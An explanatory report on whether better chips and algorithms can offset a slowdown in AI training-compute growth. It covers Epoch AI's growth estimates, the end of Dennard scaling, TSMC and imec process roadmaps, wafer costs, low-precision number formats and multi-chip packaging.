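# If computing power for AI stops growing so fast, can better chips and better algorithms make up for it?

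## What drives AI progress, and what would it mean for compute growth to stall?

An AI model learns through training, in which a computer works through a large body of text, images or practice problems and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computation used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 each year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware got better. Over the same years, researchers found training methods that need less computation for the same result. Progress therefore depends on three inputs that multiply together: spending on chips, better chips, and better algorithms.

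The two hardware inputs may not keep growing at this pace. Each generation of chips is harder to make than the last, and spending on them cannot outgrow the rest of the economy for ever. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose assessment of AI drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, consider it plausible that progress through 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. The outcome depends partly on whether better algorithms can make up for slower hardware growth.

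### Counting the computation

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

Four factors determine training compute:

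training compute = dollars spent on hardware × FLOP per second per dollar × training time × utilisation

The second factor is price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys. For illustration, a developer with $3 billion could buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, their combined peak is 10^20 FLOP per second. A run achieves only a fraction of that peak, called utilisation, partly because chips are idle some of the time while they wait for data. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) performs roughly 3×10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 4's training run.

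One can also replace the first two factors with the number of chips times the speed of each chip, which gives the same product. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, speed per chip has doubled but price-performance has not changed. Claims that "chips are getting better" often rest on one of these measures when the other is the relevant one.

The compute stock is the total capacity of all existing AI chips, or of those one company holds. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A large training run uses only part of the stock, which also serves users' requests and runs the smaller experiments in which researchers test ideas.

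Then there are the algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires. If a method from 2026 reaches some level with a ninth of the compute that a 2024 method needed, efficiency has risen ninefold. The word "algorithmic" is a little loose here, because, as Epoch AI points out, the usual measurements also pick up gains from better training data. Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

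effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency (relative to a reference year)

A run of 10^26 FLOP with the 2026 method then has an effective compute of 9×10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms, because a developer using the 2024 method would have needed nine times the hardware, or nine times as long, to match it. This is a simplification because it assumes the ninefold gain is the same for runs of every size, while some improvements give larger gains in larger runs.

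### Why growth rates add

Gains from training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their contributions are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which add. Training compute that grows 5× a year gains log10(5) = 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, a common working figure within a wide range of estimates, it gains 0.48. Together they gain 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, or 15×, with compute supplying about 60% of the growth and algorithms about 40%.

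Logarithms are also useful because each tenfold increase in compute tends to bring a roughly similar gain in capability. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a set of projections from 2025, found that scores on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, had recently risen by about 14% for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that holds, steady gains in capability require compute to grow by the same factor each year, which means ever larger increases in spending and in the number of chips.

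### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for the annual growth rate is 4× to 6×.

Other growth figures cover different groups of models or different years. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, across all fields of AI, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.2× a year after 2018, more slowly than before. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because researchers had at first run small experiments on hardware that could do far more, but needed large dedicated clusters beyond about 10^22 FLOP. Since then, growth has been steady enough to make useful projections. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× to 5× a year would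 put the largest model at 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2×10^25 FLOP.

A trend line fitted to six years of data is a poor guide to the most recent year, though, and developers disclose less than they used to. A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter mentions in passing that capabilities improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth".

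Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each component of the growth, using 63 frontier models released since 2018. A component's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the logarithms for all components.

| Component | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 0.23 | about 40% |
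| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 0.18 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 0.15 | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6×. A direct fit to the same models' training compute gives 4.2×, and the product is lower because many models' records lack at least one component. Utilisation adds little, as it appears to grow by only about 1.1× a year, though just 22 models had usable data. The share of "more chips" rises to nearly half when only the top five models are counted instead of the top ten.

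Calculating the identity in dollars gives much the same result. *AI in 2030* puts growth in the up-front cost of the hardware in AI clusters at 1.9× a year and growth in price-performance at 1.3×. Multiplying these by 1.53× for longer runs and 1.1× for utilisation gives 4.2×. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the numbers come from different datasets. Price-performance has also improved faster lately. Epoch AI measures a gain of 1.49× a year since 2023, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

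Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Longer training runs account for another third, but that growth may be near its end regardless of chip production or budgets. A developer who starts a long run commits to today's chips and algorithms, and a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake it. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must finish by a fixed date delivers effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's figures of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for price-performance make g about 1.4 a year and the longest sensible run 8.6 months. Frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027 on trend (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). They may have stopped lengthening well short of 8.6 months, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that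 frontier runs had settled at about two months.

For language models since 2020, run length has grown about 1.4× a year. Without that, the 5× annual growth in training compute would fall to roughly 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster. Longer runs could offset a little of a slowdown elsewhere, because developers gain less by waiting to start a run when progress is slower. Under the formula, if chips stopped improving, the optimal run length would rise from 8.6 months to about 11.

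### Three events that go by the name of a stall

People who predict that compute growth will stall can mean quite different things, and the consequences differ by a lot.

Chips might improve more slowly. If their price-performance stopped improving while spending kept growing as before, annual growth in training compute would fall by 0.17 orders of magnitude, from 0.70 to 0.53, or from 5× to about 3.4×. That is still very fast, but all of it would have to come from larger budgets and longer runs.

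Spending might stop growing. This would slow compute growth more, but the compute stock would still grow, because a company with a flat budget still buys chips every year. *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has lately grown about 2.5× a year. If annual spending went flat after a long period of such growth, while price-performance kept rising 1.49× a year and no chips were retired, the stock would grow about 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, slowing towards 1.49×, the pace of chip improvement alone. If price-performance froze as well, the stock would grow 1.6×, 1.4× and 1.3× in those years, and the growth rate would keep falling towards zero. Limits on factories or electricity can have a similar effect even when buyers have the money, because the extra spending then pushes up prices.

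The stock of AI chips could itself stop growing if purchases fell so far that they only replaced chips that wear out. Even then, the largest training runs could grow for a while by using a larger share of the stock. According to *AI in 2030*, a single frontier run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, which is how training compute could grow 4–5× a year while the stock grew 2.3×. Using the entire stock would allow a 40-fold increase, a little over two years of growth at the present rate, but a developer would have to take over every other owner's chips and stop all other uses of them.

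In arguments about transistors, process nodes and physical limits, a stall means that chips improve more slowly. In arguments about capital budgets, power supply and factory output, it means that developers' annual purchases of computing power stop growing. The strictest meaning is a fixed stock of compute, which is assumed in the thought experiment where algorithms have to advance alone, with or without help from automated researchers. Many forecasts assume something milder than any of these. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028 but never stops.

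### What algorithms might do when compute slows

The optimistic view is that better algorithms would sustain progress if compute growth stalled. The modest version assumes only that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its old rate, regardless of hardware. If training compute stopped growing entirely, progress would then fall from 1.18 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, using the illustrative figures above, and what now takes one year would take about two and a half. The ambitious version assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up because AI systems increasingly do the research. Cunningham and colleagues call the extreme case self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

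The pessimistic view is that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, which could happen in two ways. Researchers find and check new methods by running experiments, so they may discover less when experiment compute stops growing. And if a method's benefit grows with the size of the training run, developers who can't build larger runs miss the larger benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises both possibilities and concludes that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Whitfill and colleagues model the first possibility, assuming that experiment compute is the only scarce input to algorithmic research. In their model, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of efficiency. They acknowledge that this result depends mostly on their assumption, which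 rules out from the start a world in which automated researchers drive progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The formula "training compute × algorithmic efficiency" holds whether or not the two factors move independently, so it doesn't establish whether slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. If the growth of training compute fell by half, from 0.70 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, and efficiency kept growing at 0.48, effective compute would still grow 6.7× a year. If efficiency growth halved too, effective compute would grow only 3.9× a year.

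## Is chip manufacturing improving more slowly than it used to?

Yes, but how much more slowly depends on the measure. In the late 2010s, each new generation of leading chips increased the number of logic transistors per unit of area by the equivalent of 34% to 44% a year. The generations that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and Google, plans through 2029 would increase it by only 6% or 7% a year. Clock speeds had nearly stopped rising long before this, but the energy needed for each operation is still falling at a useful rate.

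### What Moore's law claimed

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip does arithmetic by switching billions of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest had been doubling every year as manufacturing improved. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging and testing over more of them, but with too many, defects ruin a larger share of the chips. Moore expected the yearly doubling to continue for ten years. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, or 41% a year, which is what people now usually mean by Moore's law.

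So Moore's law was about both density and cost. Doubling density every two years cuts the cost of a transistor by 29% a year if the price of a square millimetre of finished chip stays the same, but not at all if that price doubles too. The law didn't cover how fast transistors switch or how much power they draw, and improvements in speed and power use had a separate explanation.

### Why smaller transistors used to run faster

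In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The electric field inside the transistor stays the same, so it behaves as before. It needs k² times less charge to switch and carries k times less current, so it switches k times as fast. Its power use, which is voltage times current, falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, a chip of the same size gives off no more heat than before.

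With k = 1.4, roughly one generation, a chip of the same size had twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, at the same total power. It could do 2.8 times as many operations per second, and each operation used 2.8 times less energy. This is Dennard scaling, and for three decades it made transistors faster and more energy-efficient as they shrank.

Dennard scaling, the pattern in which transistors shrank without producing more heat per unit of chip area, ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. By then chips ran at a little over one volt, and leakage already wasted a good part of their power. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of k fits k² as many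 into the same area, but each one's power at a given clock speed falls only by a factor of k. The heat per square millimetre therefore rises by a factor of k with every generation. In 2004 Intel dropped its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processors.

Parallel processors worked poorly for programs whose steps depend on one another, but they suited AI very well because its large matrix multiplications split into many small calculations that can run at once.

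### Four measures that slowed at different times

| Measure | Earlier pace | When it slowed | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | up 33% a year, 1985–2004 | about 2004 | up 2–3% a year |
| Operations per joule | doubling every 1.6 years, or 56% a year | after 2000, again after 2018 | up 10–13% a year from manufacturing alone |
| Transistor density | up 35–41% a year | after 2020 | up 6–7% a year |
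| Cost per transistor | down about 29% a year when density doubled at constant area cost | during the 2010s | little or no fall |

The clock speeds of Intel's desktop processors rose from 16 MHz in 1985 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest reached 6.2 GHz, but only in short bursts. Nvidia's H100 runs at just under 2 GHz.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. Later work put the doubling time after 2000 at 2.5 to 3 years. Those figures cover whole computers, so they include gains from better design. The recent energy figure in the table covers only the gains from TSMC's newer processes, so it can't be compared directly with the older ones.

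### TSMC's generations from 2015 to 2029

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name once referred to a length on the chip, but *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that nothing on an "N2" chip measures 2 nanometres. Comparisons between nodes therefore have to rely on manufacturers' claims about them.

TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and a companion page give most of the gains below. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* adds whole-chip figures for N3E, and its *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) covers the planned nodes. The N5 density figure is the one TSMC gave when it launched that node. The speed and power columns are alternatives, so a designer can run the new chip faster at the old power, at the old speed with less power, or somewhere in between.

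| Step | Volume production | Logic density | Whole-chip density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015–2018 | 3× | | up to +30% | −55% | 44% |
| N7 to N5 | 2018–2020 | 1.8× | | +15% | −30% | 34% |
| N5 to N3E | 2020–2023 | 1.6× | 1.3× | +18% | −34% | 17% |
| N3E to N2 | 2023–2025 | 1.2× | 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% | 10% |
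| N2 to A16 | 2025–2027 | | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% | 3–5% (whole chip) |
| N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 | 1.23× | 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% | 7% |
| A14 to A13 | 2028–2029 | 1.06× | | | | 6% |

The yearly rates are based on calendar years, so counting in months would change them. N3E went into production in mid-2023 and N2 in the last quarter of 2025, so the rate for that step was closer to 8% a year than 10%. The first row makes N16 look like more of an advance than it was, since it was hardly denser than the 20 nm process of 2014. Counting from 2014 gives 32% a year for the increase to N7. TSMC states A16's gains relative to N2P, a refinement of N2 with the same design rules, so the rate can still be counted from N2's starting date.

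Chip density is still growing more slowly than it used to. From N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028, logic density rises about 2.4 times and whole-chip density about 1.8 times, whereas doubling every two years would have meant a 16-fold increase. At A14's rate, logic density takes ten years to double. Annual rates are the fair comparison because TSMC now releases more small steps than it used to, and comparing one of them with a full generation from the 2000s would exaggerate the slowdown.

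N2, the newest process in production, brought in 3% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). After N2, the roadmap splits in two. Makers of phones and laptops get a new version every year, often one that lets them reuse old designs. A13, for example, is a uniform shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area, according to TSMC (2026). Makers of AI chips get a new process every two years, first A16 and then A12 in 2029. Both deliver electricity through the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signal wires.

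TSMC has not published figures for A12's gains. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If that is right, whole-chip density on the AI line will rise by a factor of 1.28 to 1.32 from 2025 to 2029, which is again 6% or 7% a year.

Energy efficiency gains have slowed less than density gains. The 25–30% cut in power from N2 to A14 means 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations per joule, or an improvement of 10–13% a year, compared with about 30% a year from N16 to N7. After Dennard scaling ended, the usual complaint was that chips had room for more transistors than they could power. On TSMC's newest nodes, energy efficiency improves faster than density, which eases that problem a little.

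### Memory cells shrink less than logic

The figures in the whole-chip column are lower than those in the logic column because chips contain more than logic. TSMC calculates whole-chip density for a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the fast memory built into a logic chip) and 20% analogue circuits.

From that, we can roughly estimate how much the rest of the chip has shrunk. Suppose such a chip takes up 100 mm² on N5. On N3E the logic half shrinks 1.6 times, from 50 mm² to 31, while the whole chip shrinks 1.3 times, to 77. That leaves about 46 mm² for the memory and analogue circuits, which took up 50 mm² on N5. TSMC kept the standard memory cell the same size on N3E as on N5. These SRAM cells are hard to shrink because each one stores a bit with six transistors that must be closely matched, and random differences between transistors grow as they get smaller. Engineers had also already packed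 the cells so tightly that there was little space left to save.

Memory density improved somewhat with N2. TSMC and Intel both claim about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their newest processes, a little under 20% more than before. The same calculation for A14 suggests that memory and analogue circuits together shrink about 1.17 times, not much less than logic. But a 20% gain after five years is still slow, and AI chips need a lot of this memory to keep data close to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

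### The longer roadmap

The main public guide to chip manufacturing beyond 2029 is the roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia and others. It gives two actual dimensions of the chip. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor to the next, and the cell height is the height of the small rectangle that holds a basic logic circuit. The area of a circuit is roughly proportional to their product.

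The gate pitch is close to its minimum. *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that it is 48 nm today and will shrink to 45 nm at A14 and 42 nm at A10, then stay there. Further gains have to come mostly from shorter cells. imec's way of shortening them is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the n-type and p-type transistors that now sit side by side in logic circuits.

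| Node | imec's date | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to A10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | about 80 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | about 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.5 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 2.1 |

*Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) gives the heights for A10 and A7, and *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, from the Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026), gives the dimensions for A5 and A3. The last column is the inverse of the product of the two lengths. It implies that density will double in about seven and a half years, or grow 10% a year. That would be slightly faster than TSMC's plans for the late 2020s, but a quarter of the old pace.

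These are research targets, and imec has been moving them back. An earlier roadmap, which Bits&Chips described, put the A2 node in 2036, but the 2026 edition puts it around 2041. A3 slipped from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*.

The CFET may be delayed too. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that stacking complicates manufacturing so much that mass production is feasible only from the A7 generation onwards, which the mid-2026 roadmap placed in 2033. But in November 2026, imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, expected commercial use only in 2036, according to a trade report on 凤凰网. TSMC has shown a CFET test circuit of about 1,000 transistors, but no company has announced a date for volume production. If the later date holds, chipmakers will have to build the A7 generation with transistors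 that still sit side by side.

Near-term target dates have been more reliable. TSMC started N2 production in the quarter it had promised. In April 2025 it announced A14 for 2028, and in October 2026 it still planned trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點*. A16 has moved from 2026 to 2027, which TSMC attributes to its customers' schedules. The gains expected by 2029 are therefore small but fairly safe, while any gains in the mid-2030s depend on a device that nobody yet mass-produces.

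### Why each step costs more

The machines that print circuits are one reason. They use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the width of the finest line they can print is proportional to the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The Dutch company ASML now sells "high-NA" machines that raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so the finest line can be 40% narrower. The new machines cost $400 million each, roughly twice as much as the older ones, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

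TSMC will not use high-NA EUV lithography machines for any node it has announced up to 2029. Kevin Zhang, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said that its engineers keep finding ways to shrink chips with the older machines, and called high-NA "very, very expensive". Intel intends to use the new machines from 2027 or 2028. TSMC's decision may mean that shrinking chips no longer justifies the cost of better tools, or that TSMC can still make a large improvement by adopting them later. The second reading has a precedent. EUV itself arrived many years late, and in the meantime manufacturers used older light sources and printed the same layer in several passes.

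Finished wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, have also become more expensive. TSMC does not publish its prices, but Khan and Mann (2020), in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, estimated that a wafer cost about $4,000 at 16 nm, $9,300 at 7 nm and $17,000 at 5 nm. From 16 nm to 7 nm, the price rose by a factor of 2.3 and logic density by a factor of 3, so a logic transistor became 22% cheaper over three years. From 7 nm to 5 nm, both rose by a factor of 1.8, so the cost per transistor did not fall. The 5 nm estimate dates from that node's first year, when prices tend to be high, so transistors may still have become somewhat cheaper. Transistors will be cheaper at A14 than at N2 only if a wafer costs less than 1.2 times as much.

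Part of the increase in price is profit. TSMC's gross margin rose from about 53% in 2020 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. On average, a wafer that costs TSMC $100 to make went from selling for about $213 to about $298. Physical limits on chipmaking didn't cause that 40% increase, and stronger competitors or weaker demand could reverse it.

Research has become less productive too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wage of a skilled worker. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing about 35% a year. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, and output per researcher fell by nearly 7% a year.

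This measure is rough because it attributes all of those researchers' effort to density, when many were working on power, reliability or memory. But the period ends before the recent slowdown. If density now grows 7% a year rather than 35%, output per researcher has fallen at least another fourfold, even if the number of researchers hasn't grown since 2014.

The study also shows that for more than forty years the industry kept up with Moore's law by spending more. Spending even more could presumably restore some of the lost pace, and the AI boom gives the industry the revenue to try. But TSMC's plans to 2029, made during that boom, show little sign of a speedup.

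### A law often declared dead

People have announced the end of Moore's law many times, and each time engineers found a way round the obstacle. They changed the insulating material inside the transistor, reshaped its channel into an upright fin, adopted EUV and, with N2, wrapped the gate all the way round the channel. This record is a reason to doubt claims that this time is different.

Robert Colwell, then at the US defence research agency DARPA, said in 2013 that Moore's law would end around 2020, or 2022 at the latest, at 7 nm or 5 nm. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap concluded in 2016 that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical after 2021. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead in 2017 and has said so again since.

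TSMC has brought two more generations into volume production since 5 nm and has dates for others, but density growth fell from 34% a year up to N5 in 2020 to 17% a year on the next step. The forecasters were therefore wrong if they meant that shrinking would stop. If they meant that the old rate would end, Colwell's date was close, while Huang was too early on density and closer to right on cost. Huang also has a stake in the question because Nvidia sells the design improvements that have to replace better manufacturing, and TSMC and imec have a stake in saying that progress continues.

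The edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems current in 2021 projected that the half-pitch of the finest repeating lines on a chip would reach 8 nm in 2028. A later edition moved that date to 2033, with 7 nm following in 2034. The delay is hard to interpret. It pushes back the limit on shrinking these lines, but also the gains expected before that limit. According to the roadmap, better cell layouts and advanced packaging had made finer lines less urgent. If so, the delay was partly a choice, though chipmakers tend to choose alternatives when making finer lines gets expensive.

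Forecasters in 2021 were also only partly right about the limits of memory. They knew that DRAM, the separate memory chips in every computer, was improving slowly, and its density has kept doubling about once a decade, a little faster than some expected. The stall in SRAM surprised many of them. Most of the new kinds of memory that were supposed to take over have failed, which is a reason for caution about other laboratory devices on the roadmaps.

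Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights defends Moore's law differently, arguing in The Standard that it now applies to packages that join several chips rather than to single chips. This fairly describes where performance is coming from, but it changes what the law measures, because a package with twice as much silicon has twice the transistors even if none of them is smaller or cheaper.

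AI chips have improved much faster than their transistors. Epoch AI found that chip speed in frontier training runs grew 1.41-fold a year, which is a doubling every two years, the old pace of Moore's law. A chip of fixed size that moves from N2 to A14 gets at most 1.2 times the transistors running 1.15 times as fast, and it draws 20% more power. Its performance therefore rises at most 1.38-fold in three years, or 11% a year. That is 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.15 for the trend in chip speed. At the pace planned to 2028, better manufacturing would provide at most a third of the gain needed to stay on trend, and larger packages, simpler number formats and better designs would have to provide the rest.

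## What can still make AI chips better, and where are the physical limits?

AI chips have improved faster than transistors because designers changed what the transistors do and put more of them in each package. Much of that gain can happen only once. Designers have already cut the numbers that chips calculate with from 32 bits to 4 and can hardly cut them further, and extra silicon costs extra money. The energy efficiency of conventional chips could still improve perhaps 200-fold before reaching physical limits, but engineers may approach those limits much more slowly than they used to.

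### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Between the K20X of 2012 and the H100 of 2022, the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at inference (running a trained model) rose about 1,000-fold. In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. On a logarithmic scale, better manufacturing accounted for only 13% of the gain.

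The complex instructions run on matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. An ordinary processor fetches an instruction, reads two numbers, multiplies them and stores the result, and the fetching and storing use more energy than the multiplication. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which spreads that overhead over many operations. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since 2020 can run twice as fast if two of every four neighbouring weights (the adjustable numbers in a model) are zero. To get this speedup, developers have to force the weights into that pattern without damaging the model, and they rarely do so in large training runs.

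Dally's split probably gives manufacturing too little credit. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X, and the matrix units need many of them. Nvidia's published specifications allow another split, which credits manufacturing with denser transistors and higher clock speeds, and design with whatever the other factors don't explain.

| Source of gain | Dally's split, K20X to H100 (2012–2022) | From specifications, P100 to H100 (2016–2022) | From specifications, H100 to B200 (2022–2024) |
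|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 4.8× | 1.1×, including design |
| Matrix units and other design | 12.5× | 7× | in the row above |
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 2× | 2× |
| Sparsity | 2× | left out | left out |
| More silicon | not separated | 1.3× | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 93× | 4.5× |

On this accounting, manufacturing supplied about a third of the gain from the P100 to the H100. The estimate for matrix units also looks reasonable. According to a survey of AI hardware that ALLPCB reposted, 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers would account for about a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of about 5 for the matrix units.

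The B200's gain, by contrast, came almost entirely from two changes. Nvidia put two large chips in the package instead of one, and it added support for 4-bit numbers. The manufacturing process was a variant of the one used for the H100.

### Few halvings remain

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, several for the exponent, which sets its scale, and the rest for its digits. Nvidia's 4-bit format has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one bit for the digits, so it can represent only 15 values, from −6 to 6. Models can still work with such coarse numbers because the numbers in each small block share a more precise scale factor, and because many rounding errors cancel out in long sums.

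As a rough rule, halving the bits per number doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The B200's peak throughput follows this rule exactly, rising from 2.25×10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers to 4.5×10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 9×10^15 with 4-bit numbers.

Halving the number of bits shrinks a multiplier circuit about fourfold, because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. This explains how Dally could credit number formats with a 16× gain when numbers had gone only from 32 bits to 8. But the memory and wiring that supply the multiplier shrink only twofold, so total throughput usually only about doubles with each halving.

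Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. Under the same rule, they would together give another 4×, but a 2-bit number can take only four values. Microsoft researchers have trained small models whose weights take only three values, though other numbers in the calculation still had 8 bits. Epoch AI sees little or no room for common formats to shrink further.

From the P100 to the B200, peak speed grew 2.1× a year. Without the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, it would have grown 1.8× a year, and without the second chip in the package as well, it would have grown 1.6×. Even if chips stop adding support for shorter numbers, developers who train in 16 bits can still gain up to fourfold by using the shorter numbers that existing hardware supports.

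### How much more specialised can AI chips get?

A chip that does only one kind of calculation can leave out circuits that a general-purpose chip needs. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a forum post about hardware forecasts, cites Bitcoin mining, where dedicated chips outperform general processors by orders of magnitude. It suggests that AI could see similar gains if models settled on a fixed design.

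Much of that gain has already happened, since matrix units are themselves specialised hardware. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) roughly estimate what is left in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need. No working chip could remove all of this overhead, because it needs some transistors to store the numbers and direct the calculation.

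OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, suggests a smaller gain in practice. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom for inference alone. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that, in OpenAI's own measurements, the chip has 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. The peak advantage falls to about 1.5× when the GB300 predicts several tokens at once, as it often does in production, and the GB300 still has 20–25% more throughput per package. Volume production of Jalapeño should increase in 2027, when the chip will compete with Nvidia's next generation.

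Specialisation also becomes harder when the work varies. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, need very different ratios of arithmetic to memory depending on the model and the task. It proposes combining several kinds of chip in one system, with some suited to reading long inputs and others to generating text. The gain would come from matching each job to suitable hardware, but operators would have to keep every kind of chip busy.

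### More silicon in each package

A lithography machine can expose only about 858 mm² of silicon at a time. The H100, at 814 mm², nearly fills that area, so a much larger processor must combine several chips. TSMC mounts them side by side on a base with very fine wiring and places stacks of memory next to them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin package has two large processor chips and eight memory stacks. TSMC aims to fit about ten large chips and twenty stacks into one package by 2028.

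Packaging shortens the distance data travels. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules and sending it off the chip takes 1 to 10, according to figures Ho and colleagues collected. Large packages therefore save some energy and reduce the time processors spend waiting for one another. Manufacturers can also test small chips before joining them, and throw away one bad chip instead of a whole large processor.

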